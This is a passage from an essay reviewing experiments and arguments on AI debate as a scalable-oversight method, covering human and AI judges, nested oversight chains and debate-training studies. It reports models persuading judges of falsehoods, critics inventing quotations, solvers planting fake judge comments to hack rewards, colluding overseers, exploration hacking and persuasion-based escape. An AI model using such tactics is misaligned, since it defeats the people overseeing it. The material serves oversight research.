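If the judge's preferences are circular, the debaters may be able to choose the outcome. Suppose a judge prefers a hospital to a school, a school to a flood wall, and a flood wall to a hospital. If the judge compares the school and the wall first, the school wins but then loses to the hospital. If the judge starts with the hospital and the wall, the wall wins but then loses to the school. If the judge starts with the hospital and the school, the hospital wins but then loses to the wall. Whoever sets the order can get any of the three without saying anything false or exploiting a factual error.

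A rival can help by pointing out the inconsistency. The judge might then change one of the three preferences, but the systems could keep arguing about which one. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* assumes that every bad argument has a flaw that somebody can explain to the judge, and that if the explanation is itself misleading, somebody can explain that too. If true, this would end such disputes. The assumption is attractive because it is hard to say what it would mean for an argument to be bad in a way that nobody could ever describe. But even if a good objection always exists, people have to recognise it. There is no independent record of which objections are genuine, so a system trained to object might learn to argue people out of almost anything.

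Buhl and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding value judgements from the questions their debate-trained system may answer. People would use AI systems to establish the facts but would decide for themselves what matters. However, facts and value judgements are difficult to separate. Whether a new AI model is safe enough to release, for example, depends on how much risk people will accept as well as on how the model behaves.

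A larger capability gap makes these disputes harder too. Superintelligences could offer choices that nobody has faced before, such as whether to redesign human minds. People have no settled views on such choices for a debate to uncover, so the judge would have to form an opinion during the debate. The systems shaping that opinion would be far better at persuasion than the judge is at resisting it.

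## Can people judge a dispute between systems that know more than they do?

Only experiments can show how well people judge a debate. Such an experiment needs questions with known answers, debaters who know those answers and judges who don't. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. They assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser will be right only half the time.

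### Stories the judge can't read

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debates on hard reading-comprehension questions, with judges who could not see the full text. According to Carro and colleagues, debates of one or two turns did not make the judges more accurate.

Longer debates worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on its debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including at most 250 characters of quotation, so a round revealed at most 1.8 per cent of an average story.

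The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. The judge's score was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who was 90 per cent sure of the right answer lost 0.15 points, and one who was 90 per cent sure of the wrong answer lost 3.32. At 0.05 points, another round was worth buying whenever the judge expected to learn something from it. But it had to cost something, because in an unlimited debate the debaters could have quoted the whole story.

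Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46 per cent of the wrong verdicts after debates, while the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence in 52 per cent of those after consultancies. Michael and colleagues concluded that more skilled debaters should make debate more accurate, and more skilled consultants should make consultancy less accurate. When they replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, they found no difference between the two methods, perhaps because it was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

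Akbir Khan and colleagues extended this work in 2024, again hiding the stories from the judge but using AI models as debaters. Their human judges reached up to 88 per cent accuracy, and making both debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. Persuasiveness had the opposite effect when a single consultant argued for one side unopposed. Recchia and colleagues note that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so made more mistakes.

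However, judges who can't see the text are still as intelligent as the debaters, so they can understand the decisive sentence as well as anyone once an honest debater quotes it. The quotations also gave these judges evidence that neither side could fake, which many real disputes lack. People judging superintelligences may be more like an eight-year-old who reads a whole contract and still doesn't know what it commits the company to.

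### Judges who start with an opinion

The stories were fiction, so the judges had no reason to prefer either answer. People often already have a view on questions that matter to them. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people who held mainstream scientific views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges assessed factual claims, such as that home-made cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They gave an answer, went through three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, and answered again. The AI model GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had relevant sources to cite.

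Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent in 448 debate sessions but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent in 448 consultancy sessions. Judges with mainstream views were 71 per cent accurate after debate and 56 per cent after consultancy. For sceptics, the figures were 69 and 64 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Beating a coin toss is a low standard if the AI system is usually right, because a judge could do well by always agreeing with it. Recchia and colleagues told 192 people that a model was correct most of the time but not always. They gave each person four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answers were right on three of the four. Half the participants first read arguments from the model for both possible answers, and everyone could then question it freely.

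People answered about 55 per cent of questions correctly on their own and 71 per cent with help, but they would have scored 75 per cent by accepting all the model's answers. Reading both arguments brought no significant gain overall. It did help on the quarter of questions that the model got wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

Even with this help, only 72 of the 192 participants answered that question correctly. For 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Another 40, about one in five of all participants, had caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. In a second study, people who checked the model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

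### Five hundred judges

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a larger study of 507 people in five experiments. The questions came from ten areas where science has advanced further than many people realise, such as quantum computers and synthetic embryo models. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. About half chose the false one. They then answered a narrower question on the same topic, read a three-round debate about it between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again.

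Among the 92 people who did this alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. They started below half because the researchers wrote the false answers to sound plausible. Nineteen people switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Among 80 people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which could easily be chance.

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the final figure is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and its margin of error is about ten points. It is only nine points above the final figure for consultancy, and groups of this size would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in four. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate moves people towards the truth than that it reliably leads them to the right answer.

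The table uses published figures from this study and from Rahman and colleagues to show whom a rival adviser helps. It separates judges who were right at the start from those who were wrong. For Rahman and colleagues, it covers only judges with mainstream views, because sceptics changed their minds in similar ways under both methods.

| Study and method | Started right, ended wrong | Started wrong, ended right |
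|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 36% | 42% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 13% | 43% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 44% | 41% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 11% | 35% |

Debate's advantage over consultancy was that far fewer judges gave up a correct answer, presumably because the other debater had replied to the argument against it. Debate did not correct more of the mistaken judges than consultancy did.

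Debate also gave judges a better sense of how much to trust their own judgement. In the study by Carro and colleagues, consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate, while debate raised it from 58 to 68. An overseer could make some use of judges' confidence after a debate, because those who rated theirs at 85 or more were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judges. However, only 28 per cent of judges were that confident.

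Combining several judges' answers helped more. Carro and colleagues sorted the answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. Under majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. When more confident judges got more weight, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. The final results of the two methods differed by only two groups, which is too few to show that weighting is better. The researchers formed the groups afterwards, from people who had never voted together.

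Discussing the debate afterwards did not make people more accurate. In another of the experiments, 127 people read a debate and then talked it over in small groups. They were right 63.0 per cent of the time before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after. Discussion with two AI models, one on each side, made no significant difference either.

None of this tests a jury against a liar who looks for its weak points. The debaters argued for statements the researchers assigned them, and could not steer the dispute towards questions that people usually get wrong. Carro and colleagues accept that their results describe average performance, not the worst case.

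### AI models in the judge's seat

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to AI models weaker than Claude Opus 4.5, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though this drop was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

These models mostly started with much higher scores than people, probably because their training data included the facts. To give them a mistake to correct, the researchers instructed some of them to hold the false general belief. Accuracy among these judges rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had told the models to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to give it up if the debate offered strong enough reasons, so some of them may have been following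 the first instruction rather than failing to recognise the truth.

Theories of judge hacking predict that juries are weak when their members make the same errors, and panels of AI judges showed this weakness. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 17 per cent of the time and a wrong one 9 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a right answer 11 per cent of the time and a wrong one 28 per cent. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. Enlarging panels from three judges to seven did not reliably help.

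Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. If so, people may have gained more from debate than the AI models did mainly because they knew less. The questions were hard because the facts were unfamiliar, and they did not require long chains of reasoning. Like the experiments with hidden stories, this one tested people who lacked information more than people who could not follow the reasoning.

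### Chess with two liars

A beginner and a chess master see the same board, but the beginner loses because the master understands it better. In 2023, Yudkowsky proposed an experiment based on this gap. A weak player gets advice from three much stronger players, two of whom are secretly trying to make the weak player lose. He wanted to know whether people could use AI systems to work out how to make AI safe when they can't tell which systems to trust.

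*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which Zane was the honest adviser. The player was rated roughly 800 to 900 and the advisers 1,500 to 1,600. The player's opponent was a chess program that Zane estimated at 1,200 to 1,300. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger side is expected to score about ten points out of eleven, so the player would have had little chance without help.

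The player won, but was 70 per cent sure that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had given mostly good advice to build trust, and the program then played so badly that the game ended before the liar could betray the player. At one point the liar invented a danger to the player's queen to scare the player away from what looked like the best move. The danger turned out to be real, so the lie saved the player from a serious mistake.

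The player had concentrated on judging the moves rather than the advisers, and avoided risky positions even when the advisers recommended them. The player found that judging a suggested move was much easier than thinking of one. Debate relies on the same difference. Christiano similarly says in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that verifying work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development.

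The second game had a wider gap in skill. The player was new to chess, and the advisers were rated about 1,900 on a popular chess website. This time the player lost. The decisive mistake was a capture that a liar recommended and the honest adviser called a horrible blunder. The player could follow only a move or two ahead, so the honest adviser had to argue from general principles, which the liars could do too.

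The larger gap led to the worse result, but Zane organised only two games, too few to establish a pattern. The beginner was also short of time, had trouble with chess notation and did not realise there were two liars.

In *AI debate*, Willis (2023) tried something similar with readers of an online forum. He wrote both sides of debates between imaginary AI advisers, one truthful and one deceptive, who recommended different moves. For the first position, readers saw a finished debate. The three who named a move all chose the weaker one, including a player stronger than Willis had intended the puzzle for. The two moves were close in quality, but the readers' comments show how they decided. One reader had at first preferred the truthful adviser's move, but took it as a sign of deceit when that adviser defended the move with a sequence too long to check.

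In the second position, readers could question both advisers. One reader questioned them at length and chose the deceiver's move with 75 per cent confidence. That move left the reader's side behind by the equivalent of two pawns, while the honest adviser's would have left it two pawns ahead. Two other moves the reader had considered would have kept the game level, so the reader would have done better by ignoring both advisers.

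The advisers answered the reader but not each other, so this was not a full debate. Willis pointed out that the reader never asked the honest adviser about the deceiver's plan, so the honest adviser had no chance to expose the flaw. But a rebuttal might not have been enough. Even after following the refutation for six moves with a chess program, the reader could not see why the deceiver's move was losing.

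The advisers could have settled the matter by playing the position out against each other, as in the AlphaZero example. These trials are therefore evidence about arguments in ordinary language, and they don't count against debates in the few fields where the two sides can carry a dispute through to a result.

### Will AI systems be better at research or at persuasion?

The advisers in all these experiments could mislead judges but not overpower their judgement. Yudkowsky expects that a superintelligence could overpower it. In item 36 of his list, he argues that confining an AI system works only if it is relatively weak, because the people in charge of it are not secure systems. On this view, a capable enough AI system could take over a person with words, much as a hacker takes over a computer by sending it the right input, so the better manipulator would win a debate.

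Christiano replies that this matters only if AI systems become superhuman at manipulating people before they become superhuman at research. For minds with a human mix of abilities, he thinks either could come first. But he gives several reasons to expect research to come first if that is what developers want. They would train the systems mainly for research and give them tools designed for it. Many systems would also work on it together, whereas a system trying to win a debate often works alone. Finally, research is a strange activity for humans, so they should be easier to surpass at it than at influencing one another. One of the liars in the first chess game similarly guessed that games of social deception would be among the last things at which AI overtakes people.

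If Christiano is right, there could be a period in which AI systems do research beyond human ability while people can still judge their arguments. That research might include ways to control later systems. But his argument is about the order in which abilities arrive. He agrees that AI systems will eventually be "wildly superhuman", and a superintelligence would presumably be better than people at persuasion too.

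His reasons also depend on what developers train the systems to do. A system trained by debate is rewarded for convincing a judge, so a developer who relies heavily on debate would be training the skill that Christiano hopes will lag behind. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate answers, which suggests that this skill can help judges find the truth. But their debaters were arguing about a text that contained the answer.

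The consultancy sessions directly measure how well recent models persuade people of falsehoods. In 140 sessions of the study by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o argued for a false answer to a judge who had started with the right one, and the judge switched in 51 per cent of them. When the model supported the judge's correct answer, only 10 per cent switched. The model was still more persuasive when it argued for the right answer, winning over 75 per cent of the judges who had started with the wrong one.

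Carro and colleagues used the much more capable Claude Opus 4.5, and true answers had no visible advantage. Their consultants argued for true and false answers equally often, and about as many judges switched from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The topics and participants also differed, so the comparison can't show that the newer model is better at arguing for falsehoods. The result is consistent with earlier research they cite showing that larger and more capable Claude models are more persuasive.

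A single AI adviser can thus already talk many people out of a correct belief in a few short messages, but in debates a rival of equal skill prevented most of these conversions. People also seem to have been persuaded mainly by the arguments. When Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the advisers' tactics, the most common was presenting conflicting evidence, while building rapport and telling stories were rare. A rival can answer a misleading use of evidence by supplying what it leaves out.

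A rival might be unable to counter the manipulation Yudkowsky fears, because if one message could make a judge stop weighing reasons, even a good reply would come too late. No experiment has tested this, because no adviser so far has had such an ability. The advisers in these studies also wrote only a few short messages to a stranger, and in the debates run by Carro and colleagues they knew nothing about what the judge believed.

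Overseers could keep some of these limits in place by hiding the judge's identity, changing judges often and capping the length of each message. A debate in which the judge reads only one disputed step, like those Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, would give a debater almost no chance to charm or threaten the judge. But to judge whether a research project is sound, people would have to read arguments in ordinary language, and the longer those arguments are, the more opportunity a debater has to manipulate them.

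## Does the check hold as the gap widens and the systems are trained to win?

Nobody can test how well people judge superintelligences, because none exist yet. Researchers instead create a smaller capability gap by having a weak AI model judge stronger ones on questions with known answers. They can widen the gap by using an older or smaller judge, or by handicapping it, such as by not letting it reason before it answers. AI judges are also fast enough for researchers to train debaters on their verdicts.

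*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of this kind. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and four models, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, were each tested as the judge. In three of the nine sets of questions, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

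Debate beat consultancy throughout, but consultancy is easy to beat when the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge answering alone is harder to beat. Debate did so when the judge couldn't see the article, but on the other questions it gave judges weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone. Part of debate's success in the earlier experiments with hidden stories may therefore have come from giving judges facts they were missing.

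Kenton and colleagues also let the AI systems choose which answer to defend. A lone adviser convinced the judge equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When it faced an opponent, it convinced the judge slightly less often if it was right and much less often if it was wrong. Rewarding the AI for convincing the judge would therefore reinforce its mistakes more when it advised alone than when it debated.

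### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied what determines whether debate helps. One AI model solved a programming problem or a grid puzzle and argued for its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem, and no system had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. In the consultancies, the first model argued without a critic.

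The last column of the table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
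| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, but it was still statistically significant. The two small changes could easily be due to chance.

Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. The gap in solving ability doesn't explain the pattern, since Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles and still benefited. The judge gpt-oss-20B was as good as its critic at spotting wrong solutions, and it checked less often when a critic was present. It had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts in consultancies,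 depending on the format, but in only 16 to 31 per cent of its correct verdicts with a critic. With a critic present, it mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single critique. That makes sense for tasks like these, where a critic can name an input on which the program fails and the judge can work through it. Later rounds would matter more in a dispute that needs many rounds to reach something checkable.

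A wider gap makes the first condition easier to meet, because a superintelligent critic would be far better than any human judge at spotting wrong answers. But it makes the second harder to meet, because the judge has to check objections it may not understand. The same researchers added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) and reported that debate beats consultancy only once the judge is above a certain level of ability. Carro and colleagues' mixed results with weaker AI judges fit this account. But Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition would be enough by itself.

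*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tried to help weak judges by having the two advisers resolve their disagreement step by step. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, this did 6.3 per cent better than debate on average for the weakest judge, but 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse for two stronger ones. An agreed account was apparently easier for the weakest judge to follow than a debate. But two colluding systems would also produce an agreed account, so this method gives up some of the protection that rivalry is supposed to provide.

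### Putting oversight on a scale

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes with the capability gap. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist another system:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the secret killer among them.
- In Debate, a judge tries to pick the right answer after hearing both sides.
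- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects the code.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from its company and another plays its monitor, while a third decides what happens.

Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as the system trying to get past the overseer. Elo ratings are the kind used in chess. If the overseer's rating is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

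1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by their Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected that as general ability increased, skill at a game would stay flat until a model could play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model played perfectly.

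| Game | Ratings as general ability rises | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both rise, the overseer's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | The judge's rises, the debaters' stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both rise, the attacker's faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The overseer's rises, the escaping system's stays nearly flat | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 per cent is by far the highest figure, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing, so it amounts to almost no oversight. More encouragingly, more capable debaters did not fool a given judge more often, presumably because the honest side improved along with the dishonest one. But on one of the four sets of debate questions, judges with greater general ability were hardly any better at judging either.

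In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked. The working backdoors were no harder to detect, so the steep line there is weaker evidence of growing skill at deception than it appears.

All four percentages are extrapolations. The study's 14 models spanned only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, and Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines to a gap of 400 points. They also assumed the lines never level off.

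### A chain of overseers

The percentages in the table already assume the best available chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight.

In one of their examples, the target system has 500 points more general ability than the first overseer, and its rating at evading oversight is 300 points higher than the overseer's rating at catching it. Each skill rises by one point for every point of general ability, so an overseer with the same general ability as the target would have a 200-point advantage.

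If the first overseer faces the target directly, its chance of success is

1 / (1 + 10^(300/400)) = 1/6.62 ≈ 15 per cent.

A system placed halfway between them has 250 points less general ability than the target, so it is only 50 points better at evading than the first overseer is at catching it. The first overseer succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(50/400)), or 43 per cent. The middle system then faces the target with the same 50-point disadvantage and the same 43 per cent chance. Both checks have to succeed, so the overall chance of success is 0.43 × 0.43, or about 18 per cent. The same formula gives the results for longer chains.

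| Links in the chain | Overseer's disadvantage at each link | Success at each link | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 5 | −100 | 64% | 11% |
| 10 | −150 | 70% | 3% |

Shorter steps make each check easier, but they also add checks that can fail. Chains help more when overseeing is much easier than evading. If the first overseer and the target had equal ratings in the game, the best chain would have three links and raise the chance of success from 50 to 66 per cent. Developers would also face a new risk with each generation. If each carried a 10 per cent chance of permanently losing control, they would more likely than not have lost it after seven generations.

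The formula counts any failed link as the failure of the whole chain, but it doesn't measure whether people would notice. If the second system in a chain of ten has aims of its own and passes inspection, it becomes the trusted inspector of the third. It can approve a system that shares its aims or offers it something in return, and that system can do the same for the fourth. People would still receive ten favourable reports. A failure early in the chain could corrupt every system after it, while a failure at the last link would leave people with only one bad system.

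Engels and colleagues treat the links as independent and leave collusion out of their calculation. In practice, shorter steps would put more similar systems next to each other, such as successive models from one company. Kundu and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested cooperated with players they believed to be sufficiently like themselves. So keeping each capability gap small may also make the two systems at each link more likely to cooperate.

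### Training debaters to win

Most of these experiments used models that hadn't been trained to debate. Training is a harsher test because it reinforces whatever sways the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small model to win debates against copies of itself about stories the judge couldn't read. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when it heard the trained debaters. Training a consultant to persuade the judge brought no such improvement. But the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, was more capable than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story.

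Two experiments in 2026 used a judge weaker than the debaters and let it see the whole problem. In the first, Wells and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which reports the second experiment, describes their result as mixed. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. The solutions could still improve because a model that expects a harsh critic does best by offering a solution with as few weak points as possible.

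Google DeepMind ran the second experiment on harder problems, like those in an American competition for school students. One model learned two roles, solver and critic. The critic argued that the solution was wrong, and a weaker model, which the researchers kept unchanged, voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes went to the solver, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

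For comparison, a solver was trained on the judge's votes without a critic. Its reward kept rising, while its accuracy first rose and then fell. It learned to include comments in its solutions as if the judge or the critic had written them. These appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions when training was 30 per cent complete, and in nearly all later. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

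With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. At its best, the solver got 74.7 per cent of new problems right, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the right answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45 per cent of the difference:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

Two percentage points is a small gain. Avoiding the later decline matters more, since developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

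The critic also hacked the judge. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of its criticism, it wrote more and more, won nearly every debate and ruined the training. The researchers had to limit its criticism to 150 words. They think debate training leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players, but they accept that a short limit may keep a critic from explaining a subtle error.

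The researchers then widened the gap by stopping the judge from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words. The critic now invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply kept the judge more accurate and brought the solver's accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. This improvement came even though the replies relied on bold type, capital letters and accusations, unlike the careful exchanges that the theory describes.

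Another test suggests why judge hacking is so hard to avoid. When the researchers cut the number of training problems by four fifths, skill at mathematics carried over to new problems much less well, but skill at pleasing the judge carried over almost as well as before. One explanation is that a trick that fools the judge may work on every problem, while a mathematical method works only on some.

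They also trained a critic with access to the right answers. It learned to distinguish good solutions from bad ones, but made slow progress when its reward depended on convincing the judge. Having the right answer was of limited use when the judge could not recognise it, as in the pairings where debate failed for Elasky and colleagues.

The capability gap in the main experiment was modest. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7 per cent of the new problems, about eight percentage points less than the best solver trained by debate. The results are good evidence that a critic can slow judge hacking across a gap of that size when answers are either right or wrong, but they do not show what happens when the judge cannot follow the solution at all.

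The models also did not start with aims of their own. When the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers, training soon overrode the instruction, but they consider this a mild test. They warn that systems already set against their developers could easily collude to fool the judge. They would therefore begin debate training before a system turns against its developers, to steer it away from collusion.

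### AI systems as judges of safety research

The DeepMind team expects current AI models to judge the training of the next generation, while people design the rules and audit the results. For research on AI safety, the judge would have to recognise good work without an answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can do this. The test used 92 pairs of research proposals on which experienced researchers had strong preferences after discussing their disagreements. Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for the researchers.

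With only 92 pairs, random guessing would do at least as well as Fable about once in 25 attempts, so the result is fairly weak evidence that the model can judge such proposals better than chance.

The experts may sometimes be wrong, and the models had no debate to help them. Baig and colleagues built the test because developers hope to automate safety research, which includes both proposing and evaluating ideas. A critic could point out a confounded experiment, but the judge would still have to decide how much the flaw matters.

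### Scoring answers without a judge

Peer prediction avoids the need for a judge who understands the subject. It rewards each AI system according to how well its answer helps to predict what the others will say. Suppose two systems assess a long list of studies, half of them sound, and each independently recognises whether a study is sound 90 per cent of the time. If both answer honestly, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

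0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If two systems each earn a point whenever their answers match, an honest system averages 0.82 points per study as long as the other is honest. It would average 0.5 by guessing and 0.18 by always giving the opposite of its honest answer. The person keeping score doesn't need to understand the studies, so in principle the method could work across a very large capability gap.

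But the systems could do better by colluding. If they agree beforehand on an arbitrary list of answers, they match every time and earn 1 point per study. More refined scoring rules give no credit to systems that always answer "sound", but a secret list that varies from study to study would defeat those rules too. Mistakes that systems share because of similar training would also earn points. Peer prediction therefore removes the problem of the weak judge but depends completely on the systems not coordinating, and Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to coordinate.

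### What a safety case would have to assume

A developer who wanted to rely on debate would have to combine results like these into one argument. The 2025 sketch by Buhl and colleagues does this for an AI system that carries out research inside an AI company. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has made the system about as good at the debate game as it can be.
2. A system that plays the game this well gives wrong or dishonest answers in at most a small share of cases.
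3. Continued training keeps that share small while the system is in use.
4. The company can tolerate that many errors.

The first claim fails if a system deliberately avoids trying some strategy that would win, so that training never reinforces it. For example, a critic might never mention a certain kind of flaw so that it can use the flaw later. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. One test they suggest is to keep training one debater while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's score hardly falls, it was probably not holding back a better strategy.

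In a related test, DeepMind pitted earlier and later versions of the solver and critic against each other. Both seemed to stop improving before training was half complete. They may have reached an equilibrium, but the results would look the same if they had simply stopped exploring.

The second claim requires human judges who reward correct answers reliably enough, and a form of debate in which obfuscated arguments lose. The prover-estimator protocol is meant to be such a form of debate, but only for stable arguments. The third claim depends on the developer continuing to run debates and retrain the system as it meets new kinds of question.

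For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues limit what the system can do. One copy answers developers' questions but cannot run code. Another runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps twelve hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre so the system can't build up a plan over many sessions.

These limits are meant to keep the stakes of each decision low. If no single decision can do more than a hundred-thousandth of the possible damage, a system that makes 1,000 decisions before its next retraining can do at most 1 per cent of that damage. The argument fails if one decision can do all the damage. Debate training limits how often the system errs, but a system with aims of its own could save its errors for the decisions that matter most.

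Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the sketch to a slightly superhuman system, and they don't think anyone could yet use it to make a strong argument even for that system. A single research paper might be enough for a superintelligence to persuade readers to connect it to the outside world, or to give them a design whose purpose they don't see. Resetting the data centre afterwards would not undo the persuasion or take back the design.
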